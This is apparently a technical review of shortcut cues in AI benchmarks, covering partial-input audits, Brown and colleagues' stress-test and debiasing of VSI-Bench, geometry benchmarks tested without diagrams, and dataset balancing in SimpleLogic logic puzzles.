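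Some of the models could read the graphs well. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly identified most of the 20 best-connected regions for 77% of the people, but its diagnoses were close to chance. Those poor diagnoses don't show that it failed to use evidence in the graph, because the labels weren't computed from the graph and nobody knows how much 667 edges reveal about ADHD. In a generated benchmark, the graph always determines the answer, so missing information can't explain a failure.

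### Capacity, training data and simplicity

Limited capacity alone can't explain the failures. Two-layer transformers had enough depth for the two chains and solved them after training on different graphs. The path-finding models in *ALPINE* could also have represented the full solution. Capacity still matters indirectly in Ye and colleagues' theory, because it determines which training pairs only the heuristic can fit.

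The best evidence for the role of training data is their comparison of the same two-layer network trained with and without the graphs beyond its capacity, since nothing else changes. Frydenlund's experiments also support this role, though he improved learning by adding variety rather than removing graphs. Both sets of results fit the idea that models learn the algorithm when each part of it helps them on the training data. On graphs at the limit of capacity, it helps to compute the longest walks the network can, and on graphs with arms of different lengths, it helps to compute the shorter traces that make up a long one.

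A third explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules when several rules fit the data. In one version, simple rules are those with low sensitivity, meaning that small changes in the input rarely change the output. Connectivity can be very sensitive. Removing the middle edge of a ten-node chain disconnects 25 of its 45 pairs of nodes, but changes only two degrees, each by one. A preference for low sensitivity would therefore favour rules based on degrees over rules based on paths. Ye and colleagues cite theoretical work on such a preference in transformers as part of the reason models learn heuristics.

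Simplicity bias is most plausible as an explanation where the intended rule and the shortcut fit the training data equally well, as with the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues. Connectivity on random graphs is different, because a pure degree rule makes many errors there and following paths makes none. A fixed bias also couldn't explain by itself why removing some training graphs changed the outcome, though it might affect how strongly the data must favor the intended rule before a model learns it. In Frydenlund's task, the correct arm depends on a single input token, and he tested whether this sensitivity was the obstacle. If it were, naming several nodes of the arm in the question should have helped more than naming one. Naming one worked better, but he considers the result inconclusive because the extra nodes may have added noise.

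For large language models, the three explanations are much harder to separate because outside researchers can't retrain GPT-5.6 on a different selection of graphs. They can only examine its errors. A model using a degree rule would wrongly classify nodes in separate dense groups as connected, while a model that stops searching early would mostly miss long connections. The preference for "no" on long citation paths is evidence for the early stop, but the cause could be either a limit of the model or a lack of long searches in its training.

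## Auditing spatial and geometry benchmarks by withholding the image

A model's errors often have several possible explanations, but researchers can also study the benchmark itself, without access to the model being evaluated. In the simplest method, a *partial-input audit*, they withhold the part of the input that should matter and measure how well a model can predict the labels from the rest. For example, if a benchmark asks how many chairs appear in a video, they remove the video and keep the question.

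The audit estimates nuisance-only accuracy when the set of features is everything in the question's text. There are too many possible texts to tabulate the best guess for each, so the auditor trains a model to guess answers from the text and scores it on new questions. The estimate will usually be too low, because the model may miss patterns that a better one would find.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

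The method became well known through natural language inference, a task whose input is two sentences, a premise such as "Animals are running" and a hypothesis such as "Animals are outdoors". The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. A hypothesis by itself therefore has no correct label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that in 2018 Gururangan, Poliak and others trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, and these still did better than random guessing on standard datasets.

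Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The auditor chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a model from scratch on the trimmed training examples, and scores it on the trimmed test examples. Their hypothesis-only classifier was right on 70.1% of SNLI, a large three-label dataset where random guessing would be right about a third of the time. A classifier given both the premise and the hypothesis reached 88.3%.

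The correlation comes from how people made the data. For example, crowdworkers may use particular words when they have to contradict a premise. Checking examples one at a time won't reveal this, because the pattern only appears across the whole dataset.

"VQA: Visual Question Answering", the 2015 paper that introduced the VQA dataset, reported how well a model did when given only the questions, without the images.

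### What a model already knows and what it can learn

A classifier trained from scratch learns only from the dataset, while a large language model has also learned from much of the internet. When asked for the height of a refrigerator in a video it can't see, the language model can give a typical height and often be nearly right. Its good score without the image may therefore come from general knowledge, from regularities in the benchmark, or from both.

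Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to separate the two. They start from the usual *blind* test, in which a model answers the questions without seeing the images or training on the benchmark. This measures what the model already knows. They then train the same model on part of the benchmark's questions and answers, still without images, and measure how much it improves on the rest. They call the procedure the Test-set Stress-Test.

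The audit uses cross-validation. The auditor splits the test set at random into five parts, or *folds*, and trains a language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of them. The model then answers the questions in the fifth. The auditor repeats this with a new model for each fold, so every question is answered by a model that never trained on it. The language model is Qwen2-7B, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the whole procedure takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

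Each question $x$ gets a bias score $s(x)$. For a multiple-choice question, $s(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is partial credit based on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The benchmark's score is the average of $s(x)$ over all questions. Subtracting the untrained model's score from this average gives the part the model learned from the benchmark.

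| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training on other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding the scores.)

The two benchmarks with large gains both build their questions from templates. VSI-Bench asks about videos of indoor spaces, and CV-Bench asks how many objects a picture contains, how they are arranged and which is closer. MMMU's questions require academic knowledge and follow no template. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Because Qwen2-7B learned so little from the other MMMU questions, Brown and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4o's success to prior knowledge.

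The control is MMStar, whose designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so a blind test alone would suggest that the two benchmarks are about equally safe. But training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

The small gains are less precise than they look. The average probability of the correct option is the accuracy the model would have if it sampled each answer from its own probabilities. If one instead counts how often the correct option gets the highest probability, training *raised* the MMMU result by 5.4 points. The CV-Bench figure is also uncertain. Before training, the model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues scored those answers as random guesses. Counting them as wrong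 would increase the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would only reflect the model learning the answer format. Repeated runs gave gains between about 13 and 18 points.

### The regularities in the questions

Many of the patterns are simple. The answer to over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. In VSI-Bench's questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, some objects tend to come early and others late.

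Some object sizes are predictable for a different reason, which is that manufacturers standardize them. The longest dimension of the dishwashers in VSI-Bench averages 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so "90" is close to correct for nearly all of them. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so a fixed guess does badly on them. Dishwashers would vary this little in any representative sample of kitchens, but a benchmark designer can still remove the shortcut by dropping the size question for objects that hardly vary or by choosing instances of more varied size.

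Brown and colleagues look for such patterns with a second model, a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A person chooses its input features, such as the type of object in the question and the average answer for that type in the training folds. The forest trains in seconds, and researchers can check which features its predictions depend on. For the size questions, the average size of the object's category (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 97% of the total feature importance. The forest scored 61.4 on these questions, compared with 29.9 for a baseline that used only the most frequent answers.

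Hand-made features can leak the label. For example, a feature might record how often a question's correct answer was also correct in the training folds. Computing it requires knowing the answer, so the forest would receive information about the answer as input. Brown and colleagues excluded such features and give a simple test for them, which is to shuffle the labels of the held-out fold and check that no feature changes.

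Overlap between folds can also inflate the score. VSI-Bench asks many questions about each scene, and a random split puts some in the training folds and others in the held-out fold. A model could then learn facts about a particular room instead of patterns in the benchmark. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the forest's overall score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of the questions about order of appearance. The frequency baseline scores 34.0, so the forest lost nearly half of its advantage over that baseline. The language model's gain changed much less, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Brown and colleagues advise benchmark designers to report scores from both kinds of split.

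### Shortcuts learned from other data

These patterns can raise a model's score even if its developer never trains it on test answers, because anyone can produce more data with the same templates. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions about other rooms and trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that accepts video, on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video, and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The model had learned to answer a good part of the test from the questions alone, though none of the test questions were in its training data.

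The gain of 20.4 points with the video is barely larger than the gain of 18.8 without it. Better use of the video could still account for much of the improvement, since a model that can answer from a shortcut may rely on the video when it is available. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that, in general, a successful partial-input baseline establishes that a cue exists but leaves open whether models use it. To find out, one has to change the cue without changing the correct answer and see whether the model's answer changes.

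### Removing the predictable questions

Once each question has a bias score, the obvious remedy is to delete the questions with the highest scores. This idea also comes from language benchmarks. Zellers and colleagues built SWAG, a 2018 benchmark on how a described situation continues, by selecting wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers couldn't reject. AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, deletes whole questions instead. It repeatedly trains classifiers on random portions of the data and deletes the questions they most reliably get right when those questions are left out of training. The classifiers usually see the full input, so AFLite may delete a question because it has a shortcut or just because it is easy. Brown and colleagues withhold the image from their classifiers, which makes them less likely to delete a question just because it is easy.

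Repetition matters because each deletion changes the distribution of the remaining answers. Suppose that of 100 counting questions, 55 have the answer "2", 25 have "3", 12 have "4" and 8 have "5". Always answering "2" is right 55% of the time. If the designer deletes all 55 questions, always answering "3" is right on 25 of the remaining 45, or 56%, which is no improvement. Deleting only 30 of them leaves 25 questions each for "2" and "3", and the best constant answer is right on 25 of 70, or 36%. Brown and colleagues' algorithm therefore deletes questions in batches and recomputes the scores after each batch. It stops when it has deleted as many as the designer allows or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

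VSI-Bench-Debiased, the released version of VSI-Bench, was made with a separate filter for each type of question rather than with this algorithm. The filters used statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, leaving 2,362. The table gives the scores of LLaVA-Video-7B before and after training on the 10,000 generated questions.

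| Test set | Training | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | before | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original | after | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased | before | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased | after | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Filtering lowered the trained model's blind score by 12.7 points and its score with video by 8.4, so the difference between them rose to 16.7. This increase is more informative than the drop in the blind score, which is weak evidence of success on its own because the filters targeted questions that are easy to guess. Deleting 54% of the questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 across ten draws, so the increase must be due to which questions were removed. For Cambrian-S, another video model, filtering raised the difference from 19.2 to 26.0, while random removal left it at 19.4.

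The effect was much smaller for most of the other five models that Brown and colleagues tested, with changes between −0.5 and 2.2 points. The two that gained more had the highest blind scores on the original set. This pattern is what one would expect if the other five had not learned the shortcuts, since removing a shortcut affects only a model that has learned it.

The automatic algorithm did less well than the hand-written filters. When it removed 54% of the questions, working within each question type, it gave differences of 14.1 to 14.7, still above those from random removal. A version that ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical questions together, and removed 19.5% of the set, had no clear effect. On MMMU, where there was little to remove, deleting the 100 highest-ranked questions moved the difference from 6.7 to 7.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, well within the range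 of 1,000 random deletions. Brown and colleagues call this a weak negative control, because the same model's difference barely changed on the debiased VSI-Bench either.

### What deletion costs

The scores in the table imply that the trained model averaged 64.3 on the removed questions with the video and 55.5 without it, so the video still added almost nine points. Deleting these questions reduced the shortcut's share of the score but also discarded some visual questions.

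Shortcuts also remain in the debiased set. Training raises the score without the video by 11.7 points, about two thirds of the 17.4 points it adds with the video. Brown and colleagues didn't rerun their stress-test on the pruned questions, and they warn that pruning may have created new patterns in the answers.

The filters also changed the mix of questions, deleting 324 of the 378 medium-difficulty relative-direction questions but only 5 of the 217 easy ones. Easy direction questions rose from 4% of the benchmark to 9%, so averages over the old and new sets weight the skills differently. Brown and colleagues therefore offer the debiased set as a separate test, not a replacement. The new mix probably doesn't explain the larger difference between the video and blind scores, since randomly deleting the same number of questions of each type left that difference at 12.4.

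There is also no single correct list of questions to delete. The language model flagged 200 questions for removal and the random forest flagged 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The lists differ partly by design, because the language model's list ranks questions by how much training helped and the forest's list ranks them by the final score. But replacing Qwen2-7B with Llama 3 8B under the same procedure also changed about 40% of the top 1,000.

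Instead of deleting questions, a designer can resample the answers, rewrite the questions or, in a generated benchmark, change the generator. Geometry benchmarks offer examples of changing the generator, because a program often produces both the text and the diagram.

### Geometry problems with and without the diagram

A geometry problem usually comes as a text and a diagram, so an auditor can withhold the diagram and test a model on the text alone. MathVerse, a 2024 benchmark, found that some models did better without the diagrams. Results from 2026 benchmarks still differ on how much diagrams matter.

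Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalAnalyticGeo*, generated AnalyticGeo7K, a set of 7,043 problems about circles, ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas with numerical answers. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoChallenge*, generated about 90,000 problems with four possible conclusions each, any number of which may follow from the given conditions. An answer is correct only if it selects all the conclusions that follow and no others, so random guessing succeeds one time in 16. The 7,000 problems in *TriGeoBench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) come from Chinese school exams instead of a generator. The table gives selected results in percent.

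| Benchmark | Solver | Text and diagram | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnalyticGeo7K | Gemini 3 Flash | 77.6 | 36.0 |
| AnalyticGeo7K | GPT-5.2 | 73.1 | 42.0 |
| AnalyticGeo7K | GPT-4o | 23.2 | 18.8 |
| GeoChallenge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| GeoChallenge | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.6 | 51.2 |
| GeoChallenge | Humans | 94.7 | 42.9 |
| TriGeoBench | Seed-2.0-Pro | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| TriGeoBench | GPT-5.4 | 66.8 | 62.2 |
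| TriGeoBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.0 | 49.5 |

A geometry problem often still has a correct answer when its diagram is withheld, so a text-only score of 82% does not by itself show that the benchmark is flawed. The same score from a hypothesis-only baseline would, because a hypothesis has no correct label without its premise. One example is the problem "Triangle $ABC$ has $AB = AC = 5$ and $BC = 6$. What is its height above $BC$?" The height splits the base into two halves of length 3, so it is $\sqrt{25-9} = 4$. A diagram may help the solver see this, but it adds no information, so a model that gets 4 from the text alone has solved the problem.

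Nuisance-only accuracy measures a shortcut only if the benchmark isn't meant to test the retained features. If the text states the whole problem, a model can compute the target function from the text alone. A high text-only score is then evidence against the claim that the benchmark tests vision, but not against the claim that it tests geometry.

### When the text is complete

The text of each GeoChallenge problem fully specifies the conditions that the diagram displays. Zhang and colleagues note that removing the diagram lowered their human solvers' scores by 52 percentage points and most models' scores by only a few, and they conclude that the models make weak use of diagrams. That description is fair, but a model that works well from a complete text doesn't need the diagram. The extended-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 75.6% from the text alone, close to the 75.9% scored by GPT-5-nano,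 the best model with diagrams.

The human results also need careful reading. The solvers were two graduates who had three minutes per problem and, without a diagram, presumably had to draw their own. That is little time to find a proof, since the generated proofs average 17 steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many questions can be settled by looking at the figure, without a formal derivation. For example, two lines that look parallel in an accurate drawing probably are. The diagram can therefore be the shortcut in a benchmark of geometric proof, and withholding it gives a purer test of that skill.

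A more useful audit of GeoChallenge would withhold the conditions as well as the image, leaving only the four candidate conclusions. The generator produces some of the false conclusions by negating a true relation or changing a ratio. If the negated statements are mostly false, or if altered ratios look less natural than true ones, a model could reject those options without knowing anything about the figure. The ten models and two humans tested on text alone all saw the conditions, so their scores can't show whether the options give away the answer.

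Wang and colleagues included only problems in TriGeoBench whose figures contain information relevant to the solution. They point out that the wording may repeat that information and that a model may have seen public exam questions in training, and conclude that overall accuracy cannot establish whether a problem needs its image. Comparing average scores with and without the figures also settles little. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best tested model at redrawing figures as code, and human reviewers judged 73.7% of its drawings faithful, yet adding the figures lowered its score on the problems by more than six points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decrease may come from how the model handles mixed input or how its answers were graded.

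### Taking information out of the text

A benchmark that tests diagram reading needs problems that can't be solved from the text alone. AnalyticGeo7K therefore requires that $I_v \cap I_t = \emptyset$, where $I_t$ is the set of conditions stated in the text and $I_v$ is the set that a solver must read from the diagram. No condition appears in both sets, and Xu and colleagues infer from this that solving a problem requires both the text and the diagram.

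The rule is too weak for that conclusion. A problem satisfies it if the text states everything, leaving $I_v$ empty, or if the diagram contains a condition that follows from those in the text. The pipeline also appears to select for complete texts. Its last quality check compares the answer measured from the diagram with a symbolic solution computed from the text alone, which can work only where the text determines the answer.

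Text-only scores of up to 42% are therefore unsurprising, and they probably reflect real solutions, since a lucky guess is unlikely to fall within 1% of the reference value. Scores are much higher with diagrams, which indicates that diagrams help. However, some reference answers are inaccurate because they were measured from the rendered diagram. In a sample of 164 problems that Xu and colleagues solved by hand, only 82.3% of the reference answers were within 5% of the exact value. A solver that found every exact answer from the text would still be marked wrong on at least 17.7% of that sample.

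Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch and Enabling Visual Alignment*, go further and delete from the text everything a reader can infer from the diagram, including relative positions, intersections and marked equalities. Their generator first chooses abstract relations, such as which lines are parallel. A language model then adds numbers and writes the problem in words, and a second model writes code that computes the coordinates and draws the diagram. In the final stage, a language model makes the deletions. The resulting dataset, GeoCode, has about 18,000 problems.

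In the triangle example, this would remove the statement that $AB = AC$ and leave matching marks on the two sides in the diagram. The text then gives only $AB = 5$ and $BC = 6$, so the height could be anything up to 5. But 4 is still a good guess, because problem writers like whole numbers and the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 is the most familiar right triangle. Lin and colleagues mention that their language model picks such whole-number combinations for right triangles. The answer may therefore be predictable even when the remaining text doesn't determine it, and a stress-test like that of Brown and colleagues could measure how predictable it is.

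Lin and colleagues instead tested whether the shortened texts make better training data. They trained a model to reproduce the drawing code of each figure before solving the problem, once with the full texts and once with the shortened ones. On a held-out set of 268 problems, accuracy was 22.0% with the full texts and 26.5% with the shortened ones, a difference of 12 problems. On Geometry3K, an older benchmark, the difference was half a point. When the model learned to produce captions instead of code, shortening the texts led it to solve two more problems on the held-out set. Lin and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of better visual grounding, but the samples are small, and the experiment doesn't measure how well a text-only model could do on the shortened problems.

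*NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner separation because its problems are very simple. Each of the 2,500 problems involves a few points with whole-number coordinates. For example, the model may have to decide whether three points lie on a line. In one format, the text lists the coordinates and there is no image. In another, the image shows the complete figure and the text contains only the question and any answer options. Without the image, the second format has no geometric information, so a model can do better than chance only if some answers are more common than others.

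When asked whether a segment is the diameter of a circle, eight models scored exactly 52.0%, some from coordinates in the text and others from images that showed only the points. Most likely, each model gave the same answer every time, and that answer is correct for 52% of the questions. Two of these models scored 100% when they were given the complete figure. Since the constant answer scores only 52%, the image almost certainly made the difference, although a text-only audit can't determine which parts of it the models used.

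### Shortcuts that the audit can't find

If a model reaches a certain accuracy with part of the input withheld, that part was not necessary for that accuracy. But accuracy near chance on partial input does not guarantee that a dataset is free of cues, according to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in language-inference data.

Feng and colleagues prove this by construction. They add a code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the two words together determine the label:

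| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a model that sees only the premise's word, or only the hypothesis's word, is right a third of the time. A model that sees both words can look up the answer and be right every time without understanding either sentence, and neither partial-input audit detects this shortcut.

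Something similar happens in real data. When Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only classifier one more word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis alone couldn't solve. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". In the training data, several premises about children smiling at a camera are paired with hypotheses about crying children and labeled "contradiction". Feng and colleagues regard this as an artifact because the word "camera" doesn't contradict crying. But people do tend to smile for cameras, so the word is arguably weak evidence rather than pure accident. Either way, the model reaches the label without any information about what the boy in the premise is doing.

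SWAG had the same weakness. Its designers selected answers that fooled partial-input classifiers, but BERT, a stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the benchmark easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that filtering against a set of weak models may produce data just hard enough to fool those models. They add that nobody can list every shortcut in advance.

Withholding the image from a visual benchmark can't reveal shortcuts in the image itself. If a program draws the segment that answers the question slightly thicker than the others, a model with the image can use this cue, but a text-only model can't, however long it trains. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their own method finds only patterns in the text.

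An audit of the four-node connectivity benchmark would fail in the same way. Withholding the graph also removes the edge count, so the audit could detect only the uneven labels. To detect the edge-count shortcut, the auditor has to keep part of the graph, for instance by giving a classifier the degree of each node but not the edges between them.

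## Balancing a dataset by resampling, and what it costs

An auditor who finds that a nuisance feature predicts the label can remove the correlation by *balancing* the dataset, which means resampling it by keeping or dropping items until each value of the feature occurs equally often with each label. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang and colleagues tried this on logic puzzles and reported its effect and how much computing it took. They trained BERT, a model from 2018, but researchers still use their puzzles and generators.

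### Logic puzzles from two generators

Each puzzle in the SimpleLogic problem space consists of facts, rules and a query. For example, suppose the facts are that Alice is kind and Alice is tired, and the rules are "if kind and tired, then quiet" and "if quiet, then calm". The query "Alice is calm" has the label "true", because it follows from the facts in two steps. If a query doesn't follow, its label is "false". A puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives, or *predicates*, whose ordinary meanings don't affect the label. It has up to four times as many rules as predicates, and each rule has one to three conditions.

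The *forward chaining* algorithm computes the target function. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until there are no new conclusions to add. The depth of a true query is the number of rounds needed to derive it, and SimpleLogic allows depths from 0 to 6.

Over 99.99% of the possible puzzles have 30 predicates and 120 rules, so drawing uniformly from the whole space would be useless. Zhang and colleagues wrote two generators instead. One of them, rule-priority (RP), first picks the numbers of predicates, facts and rules, each uniformly from its range. It then samples the facts, the rules and a query, and computes the label by forward chaining.

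Label-priority (LP) works in the opposite order. It arranges the predicates in layers, randomly labels each one true or false, and then writes facts and rules that agree with the labels. The true predicates in the first layer become the facts. Each predicate in a later layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the previous layer and have the same label as that predicate. LP then adds random rules, but never one that would derive a false predicate from true ones.

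According to Zhang and colleagues, either generator can produce any puzzle in the space. The correct answer to a puzzle doesn't depend on which generator produced it, so a model that had learned the target function would do well on puzzles from both.

### What BERT can represent and what it learns

BERT is large enough to solve these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues prove that a BERT with $n$ layers can solve every puzzle of depth up to $n-2$, and they do it by writing down the weights. The first layer converts the text into rules and pads each rule to three conditions with dummies that always hold. In the layers after it, attention checks whether each condition is already established. The result is between 0.8 and 1 if it is, and between 0 and 0.2 if it isn't. Let $s$ be the sum of a rule's three results. The layer then computes

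$$10\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2.4)].$$

If all three conditions hold, $s$ is at least 2.4 and the output is 1. If one of them fails, $s$ is at most 2.2 and the output is 0. Each of these layers therefore performs one round of forward chaining. With these weights, the standard BERT solved every puzzle up to depth 10.

Training didn't find them. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 puzzles with each program, 80,000 for each depth, and trained BERT on one set or on a mixture of both. A third generator, LP\*, varies LP slightly to give conclusions more alternative proofs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

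| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| RP and LP | LP\* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on RP scores 95.5% on examples from RP but only 57.3% on examples from the other generator. Training on both generators doesn't solve the problem, since accuracy drops just as sharply on LP\*.

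The model trained on LP has its lowest accuracy on RP at depth 2, and its accuracy then rises as the puzzles get deeper. A model that had learned only the first few rounds of forward chaining would get worse with depth, so this suggests that the model relies on features whose relation to the label differs between the generators.

### Balancing the number of rules

One such feature is the number of rules. An extra rule can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, so the query is more likely to be true in puzzles with more rules. In RP, the query is true in 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80.

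Zhang and colleagues set three conditions for a balanced version of RP:

1. At each number of rules, half the queries are true.
2. The distribution of the number of rules is the same as before.
3. The dataset is as large as before.

The first condition is easy to meet on its own, by dropping surplus items with the more common label. But only about 170 of RP's 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules have false queries, so just 339 of those puzzles would remain, compared with 6,822 of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules. Puzzles with 80 rules would go from a third as common as those with 38 to a twentieth as common, and a model would be trained on hardly any long puzzles.

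The second condition prevents this, at a price that is easy to derive. Suppose the generator has produced $N$ items. Let $P(x)$ be the share of items whose feature has the value $x$, and $p(x)$ the share of those with a true label. A balanced set of $N'$ items needs $N'P(x)/2$ items of each label at $x$. The rarer label supplies only $N\,P(x)\min\{p(x),1-p(x)\}$. Hence $N'$ can't exceed $2N\min\{p(x),1-p(x)\}$ for any $x$, and the value with the most lopsided labels sets the limit. The number of items to generate for each item kept is

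$$k=\frac{N}{N'}=\frac{1}{\min_x\,2\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}}.$$

To meet the third condition as well, the designer has to generate $k$ times the original dataset. At 80 rules, $k$ is $1/(2\times 0.073)$, or about 6.8. Zhang and colleagues generated ten times the data, 5.6 million puzzles, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine, and balanced those that had up to 80 rules. They estimated that extending this to 110 rules would need $k$ above 100 and more than 200 hours.

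Puzzles with up to 80 rules make up 90% of RP. In the other 10%, the rule count still predicts the answer at least 93% of the time, if the trend continues. The rule count's nuisance-only accuracy in the balanced set is therefore about 54% or 55%, slightly above the 50% that complete balancing would give.

A designer who doesn't mind changing the distribution can drop the second condition. The share of items kept is then $\sum_x P(x)\,2\min\{p(x),1-p(x)\}$, which is twice the error rate of the best guesser who sees only the feature. On four-node graphs, edge count has a nuisance-only accuracy of 93.75%, so one eighth of the graphs remain, all with exactly three edges. Balancing these graphs under the second condition is impossible because every edge count other than three occurs with only one label, which makes $k$ infinite.

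### The effect on accuracy and transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained a second BERT on the balanced data. The table gives both models' accuracy at depth 6.

| Trained on | RP | Balanced RP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced RP | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The first model loses 7.2 points on the balanced test set. Zhang and colleagues write that only its use of the number of rules can explain this drop. That is a little too strong, because the second model also loses 2.6 points, although its training data gave it much less reason to use that feature. Balancing replaces many true queries in long puzzles with false ones, which may be harder. The 4.6-point difference between the two drops is better evidence that the first model used the number of rules.

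Balanced training raises accuracy on LP by 10.8 points at depth 6 and by 6.3 at depth 5. It also raises accuracy slightly on the original RP at depth 6, so giving up the shortcut did not reduce accuracy there. But the model trained on balanced data is still 28.9 points worse on LP than on RP, compared with 38.2 without balancing. The rule count therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gap at most, unless the long puzzles that remained unbalanced matter a lot.

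### Several features at once

The number of facts and the *branching factor* also predict the label. The branching factor is the average number of predicates per rule, counting each fact as a rule with one predicate. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a high branching factor makes a query less likely to be true. Zhang and colleagues calculated what balancing these features together with the number of rules would require. For one combination of values, they added the features one at a time.

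| Puzzles in RP with | Share of true queries | $k$ from the formula | $k$ as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| and 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing several features jointly is computationally infeasible, but the figures in the table don't establish that. At two hours for each copy of RP, a factor of 55.6 would mean 111 hours, less than five days, on the machine they had. This is less time than they estimated for the rule count alone up to 110 rules. They do note that the figures are lower bounds, because each covers a single combination and others may be more lopsided.

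Some values are impossible to balance. A puzzle has at most 30 predicates, so a puzzle with 30 facts lists every predicate as a fact, and its query is always true. So even the number of facts can't be balanced over its full range, however many puzzles the generator produces. A designer can still leave out the extreme values, as Zhang and colleagues did for puzzles with more than 80 rules.

They also argue that nobody can list all the features that might predict the label. This is true regardless of the price of computing, and the argument applies to any method that removes features one by one.

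### Choosing the query last

Some features don't need oversampling, because the generator can choose the label after fixing them. *To See the Unseen* (2026) uses puzzles similar to RP, but selects a true predicate as the query with probability 0.5, which the paper describes as a way to balance the labels. If the generator fixes the facts and rules before making this random choice, the label is also independent of everything in them, including all three features in the table above and any combination of those features.

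The method has a small drawback of its own. If all the predicates in a puzzle are true, the generator has no false query to choose and must discard the puzzle. This happens mostly to puzzles with many facts and rules, so the distribution shifts somewhat towards shorter puzzles. Selecting puzzles by depth afterwards can also bring the correlations back, because depth depends on the query.

Features that involve the query can still predict the label. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) reports that in RP data, the label has a correlation of 0.431 with the number of times the query appears in the puzzle, compared with 0.277 for the number of rules. NLGraph's connectivity questions have the same weakness, because the degrees of the two nodes in the question help to predict the answer. If the question is whether a whole graph is connected,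 the graph alone determines the answer, so the generator has no query to choose.

### Later results on the same puzzles

Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on RP and tested them on LP. They found a confounder that remained after Zhang and colleagues balanced their data by depth. The depth of a false query depends on whether one searches backwards from the query, looking for rules that would prove it, or forwards from the facts until nothing new turns up. Vompa and Tammet found that balancing false queries by backward depth still leaves most of them with a small forward depth. A model could therefore tell true from false partly by how soon forward chaining runs out of new conclusions. They balance by forward depth instead.

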